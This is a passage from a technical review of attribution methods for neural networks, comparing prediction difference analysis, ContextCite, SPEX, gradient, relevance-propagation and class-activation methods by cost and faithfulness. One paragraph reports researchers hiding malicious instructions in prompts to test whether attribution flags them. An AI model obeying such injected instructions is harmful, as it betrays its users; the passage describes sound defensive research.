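| long | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The average is 0.38 + 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.66. The log-odds fall from 4.25 to 0.96 bits, so "good" has a weight of 3.29 bits.

Suppose BERT proposes "was" (0.70), "is" (0.25) and "looks" (0.05) for the position of "was", and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.93 with these words. The average probability is 0.949, so "was" gets a weight of only 0.03 bits. If replacing "was" with a marker lowered the probability to 0.88, its weight would be 1.37 bits.

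Kim and colleagues compared their method on film reviews with two fixed replacements, the padding marker and the unknown-word marker. They replaced the highest-weighted tokens one by one, up to a fifth of the review, and measured the area under the class-probability curve. A smaller area means the probability fell faster. The average area over 700 sentences was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for the unknown-word marker and 0.528 for padding. The gain is modest, and the test favours their method because both draw replacements from BERT.

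The researchers also compared the weights with sentiment tags that people had given to single words. Words tagged neutral had an average weight of 0.053 with BERT's replacements and 0.175 with padding. The ten highest-weighted tokens included 72 per cent of the words tagged positive with BERT's replacements and 64 per cent with padding. These figures measure agreement with human readers. The classifiers were right only 73 to 86 per cent of the time, so they may sometimes have relied on words that a reader would ignore.

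A better language model changes the weights even if the classifier stays the same. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the weight of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider this an improvement, but the lower weight for "film" doesn't prove that the classifier didn't use the word, because PDA gives less weight to predictable features and "film" is easy to predict in a film review.

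BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so an exact average for a 20-token sentence takes about 610,000 runs of the classifier. Kim and colleagues drop every candidate token with a probability below a threshold and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A threshold of 0.00001 left an average of 791 candidates per token, and the resulting weights had a correlation of 0.9999 with the exact ones. A threshold of 0.001 left 33 candidates, with a correlation of 0.993. Both thresholds were more accurate than always taking the 100 likeliest candidates, which gave a correlation of 0.982, because the number of plausible tokens varies from position to position.

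Even with 33 candidates per token, a 20-token sentence takes 660 runs. Weighing two tokens together requires averaging over pairs of candidates, which takes about 626,000 runs if each position has 791 candidates.

### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

For a long prompt, the user can make sentences the features. A text usually stays grammatical when a sentence is missing, although a "he" may lose the name it refers to. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this approach to find the sentences that led a language model to make a particular statement. Their method works as follows:

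1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, each subset being equally likely, and delete the rest.
2. Run the model on the shortened prompt and record the log-odds of the original statement.
3. Repeat until there are $n$ results.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, and use its coefficients as the weights.

Let $g_k$ be the log-odds in run $k$, and let $v_{ki}$ be 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if not. The fit is a Lasso regression, which minimises

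$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(g_k - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This sparsity also lets the regression work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs to explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica for a prompt of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out, which is PDA with plain deletion, would take 98 runs.

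Random deletion also helps with saturation, for instance when two sentences state the same fact and either is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1. Deleting only one of them doesn't change the score, so each would get a weight of zero. In random subsets, the other sentence is missing half of the time, so each one raises the score by 1/2 on average. This average over all subsets, with equal weight, is the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value. The Lasso's penalty shrinks the estimates somewhat.

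Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32 to 256 runs on question answering and news summaries. The average prompt had between 32 and 166 sentences, depending on the data set, and the longest had 872. The researchers deleted the one, three or five highest-weighted sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. More runs could improve it.

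They also hid malicious instructions in prompts and checked whether ContextCite gave them the largest weight. It did in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. For Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90 and 85 per cent in two sets of about 20 attacks each, so the "more than 95%" in the paper's main text doesn't hold for every set. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, and the largest weight went to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when the attack was removed, so the weight was probably right even though it was counted as an error.

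Running the deletions on a smaller model would save money, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller stand-ins give weights that match the original model's less closely.

### Words that act together

A linear model can't represent a phrase like "never fails". In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each suggest a bad performance on their own, but together they are praise. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that methods with one weight per word label both words positive. Adding a weight for every combination of up to five words isn't practical, since 100 words have more than 75 million groups of five.

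SPEX writes the output for a coalition $S$ as a sum over sets of features $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

SPEX uses the same terms as OddSHAP, plus terms for sets with an even number of members. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few of the coefficients $F(T)$ are large, and choose the masks to make these easy to find.

Each group of masks sorts the unknown coefficients into bins, and the outputs give the sum of each bin. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the masks in a known way either flips the sign of that coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which features are in $T$. The pattern of signs over several shifts identifies $T$, and an error-correcting code recovers it even if some signs are wrong. The program then subtracts the coefficient from the other bins that contain it, which may leave another bin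 with only one large coefficient.

The table shows the share of variance in the output ($R^2$) that each method explained on 10,000 new random masks per text. A negative value means the method did worse than always predicting the average output.

| Task and input length | Model calls (thousands) | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 16–22 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment, 64–127 words | 28–31 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
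| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 35–39 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 43 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions on articles, 64–127 sentences | 28–31 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The perfect score in the first row is unimpressive because a text of up to 13 words has at most 8,192 coalitions, fewer than the number of calls. Shapley values aren't defined to predict the output for random masks, so SHAP's poor scores don't show that its weights are wrong.

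The test also provides little evidence about ordinary text, because it uses fragments that nobody would write. A random mask hides about half of the words, so for a 400-word review it hides around 200 and almost never fewer than 160. A high $R^2$ means that the explanation predicts the model's output for such fragments.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls by using another regularity. When a set of words has a large coefficient, most of the sets made by leaving out one word usually have large coefficients too. In sentiment and image-captioning tasks, more than 80 per cent of those smaller sets did on average. Ensembles of decision trees learn such hierarchies well because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on random masks, fits trees to the outputs and extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients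 were enough to keep almost all of the accuracy.

For $n$ features, Butler and colleagues used $\alpha\, n \log_2 n$ calls, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8, which is 768 to 7,168 calls for prompts of 64 to 128 sentences and 4,096 to 36,864 for texts of 256 to 512 words. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX for the same $R^2$, and its $R^2$ was roughly 15 to 25 per cent higher than that of a Lasso regression without interactions. Including the time to fit the trees, ProxySPEX was about three times faster than SPEX on a small sentiment model and five times faster on a larger model for images and captions. The trees did badly on artificial functions without the hierarchy.

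### What an explanation costs

Providers of commercial language models usually charge by the token, so the cost depends on prompt length as well as the number of calls. The figures in the table are for a prompt of 100 sentences with 30 tokens each, an invented price of one dollar per million input tokens, and random deletions that halve the prompt on average. They exclude the answer's tokens.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Price |
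|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 runs | 32 | 48,000 | $0.05 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 297,000 | $0.30 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 256 | 384,000 | $0.38 |
| ProxySPEX, $\alpha = 8$ | 5,315 | 8 million | $8 |
| SPEX | 31,488 | 47 million | $47 |
| Input marginalisation, 791 candidates per token | 2.4 million | 7.1 billion | $7,100 |

Input marginalisation gives a weight to each of the 3,000 tokens, while the other methods give weights only to sentences, but few users would find that detail worth the computation. A user also needs a service that returns the probability of a given answer, not just the text.

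*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports similar trade-offs. It allows LIME 1,000 calls for each prompt of about 15 sentences. Its own method, ESCI, uses 20,000 calls to train an amortised explainer and needs none afterwards, so LIME's total reaches ESCI's after 20 prompts. ContextCite, at 32 calls per prompt, would take 625 prompts to reach the same total.

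The order of the prompt can also affect how much computation is needed. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) computes Shapley values for clarifications added to a question, and changes only the end of the prompt between calls, so a server can reuse its computation for the unchanged beginning. If an early sentence is deleted instead, the model has to process everything after it again.

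Models that write out their reasoning produce many more features, since each step can depend on every earlier one. The computation needed for the attribution methods in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) grows in proportion to the number of sentences or steps, but the number of passes needed to check the weights by removing the top-ranked steps grows with the square of that number. With 20 units in the prompt and 100 in the reasoning, removing up to a fifth of the earlier units one at a time would take about 1,400 passes.

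### Input, output and the computation in between

Even accurate weights only relate the input to the output. Two networks that give the same output for every altered prompt get the same weights, however differently their layers work.

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. In the SPEX results, both mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed it towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the well-known original problem. The weights are consistent with this, but they would look the same if the model had misread "away" for some other reason.

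Deletion also has trouble separating what a model took from the prompt from what it learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Leave-one-out reached 0.54 to 0.67 on six models. ContextCite with 64 runs reached 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, no better than chance. *Cited but Unused* attributes these results to the fact that deleting a passage withdraws support from every possible answer at once, so it doesn't force the model to choose between them. Saturation may also contribute. If the model knows a fact from training, deleting the sentence that states it may hardly change the answer, even if the model used the sentence.

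Butler and colleagues see their method as a first step that finds which inputs matter, before other researchers study how the model computes with them. They also applied it to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. They switched off random sets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. The 5,000 measurements took about two and a half hours on an H100. The resulting weights helped them choose which heads to remove while losing the least accuracy, but finding out what a head does requires looking at the information it passes on.

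## What do gradient-based and activation-based explanations compute, and at what cost?

Gradient-based and activation-based methods usually take between one and a few hundred passes, while prediction difference analysis (PDA) takes 462,250 for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. However, they compute different quantities from PDA, so needing fewer passes only helps a user who wants those quantities.

### The plain gradient

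Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's coefficient shows how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but its score responds almost linearly to very small changes $\delta$ in the photograph $x$:

$$z_c(x+\delta) \approx z_c(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

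The derivative $g_i$ serves as the coefficient. If it is large, a slight change to the pixel noticeably moves the score. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three absolute derivatives, which leaves the map without signs. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass.

They differentiate the raw score because a class probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They give this reason for a related experiment, which generated a typical image for each class. However, a raw-score map can't show a feature that counts against a class only by supporting another class.

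A large derivative also doesn't mean that the pixel contributed much to the score. Suppose the score is $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 10$. The derivatives are 2 and 0.5, so the gradient ranks $x_1$ first, but $x_1$ adds only 0.2 to the score and $x_2$ adds 5.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps of photographs are usually speckled, with strong pixels scattered over the whole picture. To find the cause, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, gradually added very slight noise to a photograph. The photograph looked the same and the network classified it correctly throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. This can happen because a network with ReLU layers is made of many linear pieces, and the derivative can jump where two pieces meet.

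Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the photograph:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

A noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked best, and the maps hardly changed after 50 samples. Computing a map with 50 samples takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

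*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that SmoothGrad's average gradient is the exact gradient of another function, the mean score over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad therefore explains a smoothed version of the network. Many programs average the gradients' absolute values instead, and the result isn't the gradient of any smoothed version.

Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random photographs and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradient maps. But they accept that the scattered pixels in the plain maps may matter to the network, in which case smoothing hides part of what the network uses. When displaying a map, they cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large derivatives that the rest can look black.

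### Multiplying by the input

A simple way to turn sensitivity into contribution is to multiply each derivative by the pixel's value, giving the weight $x_i g_i$. This takes no extra passes, and in the linear example it gives the correct contributions of 0.2 and 5.

The method always gives zero weight to a pixel with the value 0, so if 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that a sharp edge in the map may come from the photograph rather than the gradient.

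The other weakness is that a feature's weight can jump when the input crosses a threshold in the network. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) consider a unit that outputs $\max(0, x-10)$. As $x$ rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the output rises from 0 to only 0.1, but the weight jumps from 0 to 10.1. The weight exceeds the output by 10 because the method doesn't assign the unit's constant bias of −10 to any feature.

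### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids the jump by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the weight as

$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the network's output for the class. They illustrate it with $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient gives the feature no weight. On the line from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. Its average of 1/2, times the distance of 2, gives a weight of 1, exactly the rise in the output.

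The weights always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so their total can be used to check the numerical integration, which sums over equally spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, and they recommend adding steps if the total is wrong. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of features. By contrast, sampling a single feature order for Shapley values would take 10,000 forward passes for the pixels of a 100 by 100 image.

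Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide the credit differently. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other.

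The choice of baseline matters as much here as the choice of replacement does in removal methods. With a black baseline, black pixels still get zero weight, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. In a retinal scan, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive weights around the edges of lesions and negative weights inside them, and concluded that the network relies on the edges. But the weights measure the change from black, so a different baseline might have produced a different pattern.

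A clearer success came from explaining a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms had identical weights although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture that kept the network from telling these atoms apart.

### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but replaces the chain rule of calculus with a rule for sharing out the score. It begins with the class score as the "relevance" of the output unit. Each unit $j$ then passes its relevance $R_j$ to the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

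$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the parameter on its connection to unit $j$. If two inputs contribute 6 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 10, they receive relevances of 12 and −2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a principle that *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* calls conservation. When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become huge, so programs usually add a small constant to the denominator.

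Shrikumar and colleagues note that, for a ReLU network without biases, LRP's basic rule gives essentially the same weights as gradient times input. LRP produces a different explanation only if the network has biases or the user chooses other rules, such as one that favours positive contributions. Users therefore need to know which rules a program applied before they interpret an LRP map.

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduce, explains the difference between the output and its value for a reference input. It runs the network on both inputs and records the change $\Delta$ in every unit. Where the chain rule would use the derivative of a ReLU, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the ratio of the two changes:

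$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

Their example of saturation is equivalent to $f = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs 1 and a reference of zeros. From the reference to the actual inputs, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of output change to input change is therefore 1/2, although the derivative at the actual inputs is 0, and each input gets a weight of 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives the same weights, while PDA and the plain gradient give zero.

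The reference should suit the problem. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank image. For DNA, they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the weights over references made by shuffling the sequence. Averaging over several references resembles PDA's averaging over replacements, and likewise multiplies the number of passes.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different weights to two networks that compute the same function. The following pair shows how this happens:

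$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big), \qquad h = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $h$ give the same output for every input. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a reference of zeros, the Rescale rule gives the weights 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $h$. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. One table in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the Rescale rule as giving equal networks equal weights, while another lists it as doing so only under certain conditions. The example shows that the second table is right.

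The discrepancy is a defect if the goal is to explain only how the output depends on the input. PDA can't have this defect because it uses only the outputs.

### Class activation maps

Activation-based methods usually start from the feature maps, or channels, of the last convolutional layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ the number of positions. Class activation mapping (CAM), which Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies to networks that average each feature map over its positions and pass the averages to a single linear layer. The score is then

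$$z_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} + b_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij} + b_c, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the heat map. The score is exactly the average of its values plus the constant $b_c$, so each value measures what its position contributed. Computing the map takes one forward pass. But a network with other final layers has to be rebuilt and retrained first, and the map then explains the new network.

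Grad-CAM removes this restriction by using gradients in place of the linear layer's parameters:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

In a network where CAM can be applied, every derivative equals $w^c_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM map scaled by a constant, with negative values set to zero. Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer.

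In other networks, averaging the derivatives over positions can lose information. Suppose a feature map has two positions with the values 3 and 1, and the score is the first value minus the second. The derivatives are 1 and −1, which average to 0, so Grad-CAM gives the feature map zero weight even though the map determines the score. HiResCAM, a later variant described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, multiplies each value by its own derivative instead of averaging the derivatives. In this example it gives 3 and −1, which add up to the score of 2.

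Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero, so a blank region may have had no effect on the score or may have counted against the class. Grad-CAM maps have no equivalent of the blue areas on a PDA map, such as the cockatoo's body.

Both maps are coarse because the grid has few positions. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid in ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 positions, so each covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The program enlarges the map to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which smooths it but adds no detail. The value at a position can also depend on pixels well outside its square, because convolutions combine values from neighbouring positions.

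Earlier layers have finer grids but respond to simpler patterns, such as edges. According to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), researchers conventionally use the last convolutional layer because they expect it to best balance meaning and position.

Score-CAM uses no gradients. It finds the weight of each feature map by experiment:

1. Run the network on the photograph and store the last feature maps.
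2. Enlarge one feature map to the size of the photograph and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, so that only the areas where the feature map is active stay bright.
4. Run the network on the masked photograph and use the class score as the weight of the feature map.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every feature map, then add up the weighted maps as in Grad-CAM.

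Each feature map produces a different masked photograph, which needs its own forward pass. The network that Simonyan and colleagues used has 256 channels in its last convolutional layer, so it would need 257 passes, including the first. A network with 2,048 channels would need 2,049. The masked photographs may also be out of distribution.

Ablation-CAM instead sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how much the score falls. This is close to PDA with a fixed replacement, applied to channels rather than patches. The feature maps are already available, so only the layers after them have to be rerun.

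### Gradients and attention in transformers

A token can't change slightly, so gradient methods for language models differentiate with respect to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. For Integrated Gradients on text, Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of zeros as the baseline. No real token has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Explaining an older, non-transformer translation network took 100 to 1,000 steps because its output was highly nonlinear.

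Transformers also compute attention weights, which determine how much information each token takes from every other token. The forward pass produces them, so displaying them takes no extra computation. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work in which quite different attention weights led to nearly the same prediction, so attention alone is weak evidence of what the prediction depended on.

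The same survey, from 2026, names two methods as standard for transformers. Attention rollout follows the flow of information through all $L$ layers by multiplying their attention matrices $A^{(\ell)}$:

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the information each token keeps from the previous layer. Rollout takes one forward pass. Its formula contains no class score, so the map is the same for every class and can't show evidence against any of them. The other method extends LRP to the attention layers and starts from the score of a chosen class, so its map is specific to that class.

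Results about simpler networks may not hold for transformers. The survey reports that, for small changes, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients nearly agree in networks of linear layers and simple activation functions, but that this does not hold in networks with attention layers.

For long prompts, gradients take much less computation than removal. One backward pass gives the gradient for every token in a 3,000-token prompt, whereas replacing each token with hundreds of candidates takes millions of calls to the model. But the user needs a copy of the model or a service that returns gradients, and commercial services usually return only text and sometimes probabilities.

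### Passes and access compared

The table gives the counts for one class and one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 50 | 50 | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 | 20–300 | Gradients |
| LRP | 1 | 1 | Internal layers |
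| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | Internal layers |
| CAM | 1 | 0 | Last feature maps, final parameters |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 (partial) | Last feature maps and their gradients |
| Score-CAM, 256 channels | 256 + 1 | 0 | Last feature maps |
| PDA, ten samples | 462,250 + 1 | 0 | Outputs only |

If a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass, PDA takes about 231,000 times as much computation as the plain gradient and about 770 times as much as 300-step Integrated Gradients. The gap is much smaller for the faster versions of PDA. With one average patch at every fifth position, PDA takes 1,849 forward passes, about three times as much computation as 300-step Integrated Gradients.

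Unlike PDA, a gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each class. Even so, plain gradient maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 460 times less computation than PDA.

Users who can only submit inputs can't run a backward pass, but they can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input number at a time. A colour photograph of this size contains 150,528 numbers, so the estimate would take 150,528 extra forward passes, about a third of PDA's total. Most of the speed of gradient methods therefore comes from access to the network's internals.

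### How PDA's weight relates to the gradient

Let $\Lambda(x) = \ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$ be the natural log-odds of the class, and $m_i$ the mean value of feature $i$ given the other features. If the program replaces the feature with this mean instead of averaging over samples, its weight in bits is

$$W_i = \frac{\Lambda(x) - \Lambda(x_{\setminus i}, m_i)}{\ln 2}$$

For a small gap between $x_i$ and $m_i$, the change in the log-odds is approximately the derivative times the gap:

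$$W_i \approx \frac{1}{\ln 2}\,\frac{\partial \Lambda}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - m_i)$$

To first order, PDA's weight for a feature is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by how far the feature is from its expected value. If the feature is a patch, this product is summed over all the values in the patch. The formula is exact if the log-odds are linear in the feature and the feature is replaced by its mean.

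The approximation can differ considerably from ordinary PDA, which averages probabilities, even when the log-odds are linear. In the earlier example, the prediction is 0.9 for $x_1 = 1$ and 0.5 for $x_1 = 0$, so the derivative is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ if the log-odds are linear between these points. If both values are equally likely, the gap is 0.5 and the formula gives 1.58 bits, compared with 1.95 for PDA. If $x_1 = 1$ is 90 per cent likely, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the formula gives 0.32 bits, compared with 0.55 for PDA.

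The gradient of the log-odds also differs from the gradient of the raw score:

$$\frac{\partial \Lambda}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j \neq c} \frac{p_j}{1-p_c}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The sum is a weighted average of the derivatives of the rival scores, where each rival's weight is its share of the remaining probability. A raw-score map omits this term. If the program differentiates the log-odds directly, the same backward pass includes it.

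The simplified PDA of Zhou and Kainz, which estimates the change without rerunning the network, uses almost the same formula, but with the gradient of the probability. The two gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial \Lambda}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{p_c(1-p_c)}\,\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}$$

At $p_c = 0.9999$, a weight in bits is about 14,400 times the change in probability that the simplified method estimates. This factor is the same for every pixel in a photograph, so the two maps differ only in scale, and switching to log-odds would not have made the simplified method's maps any less noisy.

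Zhou and Kainz also show that several methods consist of a derivative and a multiplier:

| Method | Where the derivative is taken | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | At the photograph | None |
| Gradient times input | At the photograph | $x_i$ |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | At an input where the output is zero | Distance from that input |
| Integrated Gradients | Averaged along a line | $x_i - x'_i$ |
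| PDA, to first order | At the photograph | $(x_i - m_i)/\ln 2$ |

(The rows for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are additions to their comparison. Deep Taylor decomposition is a method related to LRP.)

The noise in plain gradient maps is more likely to come from the rapid changes in the derivative that Smilkov and colleagues observed than from the lack of a multiplier. Zhou and Kainz attribute the noise to the lack of a multiplier because, without one, the maps treat all pixels equally. But their simplified method has a multiplier that depends on the neighbouring pixels, and its maps are also noisy.

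### When the weights must differ

The gradient no longer approximates PDA well when removing a feature changes its value greatly. Suppose the log-odds are $\max(0, x-10)$, where the feature's value $x$ is 10.1 and its expected value is 5. The derivative is 1, so the first-order formula predicts a fall of 5.1, but the log-odds fall by only 0.1. If the value is 9.9 and the expected value is 15, the derivative is zero and the formula predicts no change, but the log-odds rise by 5. Replacing a dark patch with a bright one can cross many such thresholds at once.

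Saturation affects the methods differently. If one feature has pushed the output onto a flat stretch, as in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the gradient is zero, but PDA still detects the drop in output if the replacement value lies below that stretch. If two features are each enough to saturate the output, both the gradient and PDA miss them. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can credit both features because they compare the input with a reference in which neither is present.

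Even in a linear model, the gradient and PDA can disagree about features that are predictable from their neighbours. A pixel in the middle of a plain sky has almost exactly its expected value, so its PDA weight is close to zero even if its derivative is large. Suppose its derivative is 1 and it lies 1 unit from its expected value, while a pixel on the edge of a bird has a derivative of 0.1 and lies 50 units from its expected value. The gradient gives the sky pixel ten times the weight of the edge pixel, but PDA gives the edge pixel five times the weight of the sky pixel. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would also give a bright sky pixel a large weight, because it uses the pixel's distance from black rather than from the value its neighbours predict.

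## Which explanations reflect the network most accurately?

Faithfulness is how well the weights match what the network's output depends on. This dependence can be read off the coefficients of a linear model, or off a table of eight outputs for a function of three yes-or-no inputs, but neither method works for a deep network. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call it a paradox that checking an explanation requires precise knowledge of the network's behaviour, when people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

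Exact Shapley values for a photograph with 16 patches can show whether an estimator's results are correct, but not whether Shapley values describe the network well.

Looking at the maps doesn't solve the problem either. Zintgraf and colleagues show 34 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, each between a gradient map and a PDA map for the correct class. The random choice guards against flattering examples, but they give no score for either kind of map. They suggest that a scuba diver in one photograph looks more like a teapot to the network, and nothing in the pictures could show that this reading is wrong. A map can be plausible, meaning that it convinces people, without being faithful to the network. Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests.

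### Deleting the highest-weighted features

The most common test is pixel flipping, which the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes. A program removes the features one after another, starting with the highest weight, and runs the network after each step. If the weights are faithful, the class probability should fall quickly. With $p_s$ for the probability after $s$ of $n$ removals, the average

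$$A = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{s=0}^{n} p_s$$

summarises the curve, and a lower value is better. Suppose a photograph has four patches and the network gives it a probability of 0.90. Removing patches in the order of one map gives 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and in the order of another 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The averages are 0.40 and 0.55, so the first map wins. The test can also start with the lowest weights, in which case a higher average is better.

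A map can produce a steep fall without being faithful. In the review's comparison of three methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest fall at first, but the curve then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. LRP and occlusion (hiding one patch at a time) didn't have this problem.

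*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a map of random noise to the comparison as a control. Removing isolated pixels lowers the network's performance regardless of the information they contain. A method that scatters its highest weights over the picture can therefore score well even if those weights don't reflect what the network uses.

Gu and Tresp found that contextual PDA did better than PDA and LIME in a much shorter version of pixel flipping, with a single deletion at the strongest point of each map. Contextual PDA scored about as well as a gradient method that they label "GradBP". The deleted 9 by 9 patch covers 81 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.16 per cent of the picture, so the test can't assess the rest of the map or any of the negative weights.

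### How the replacement reorders the ranking

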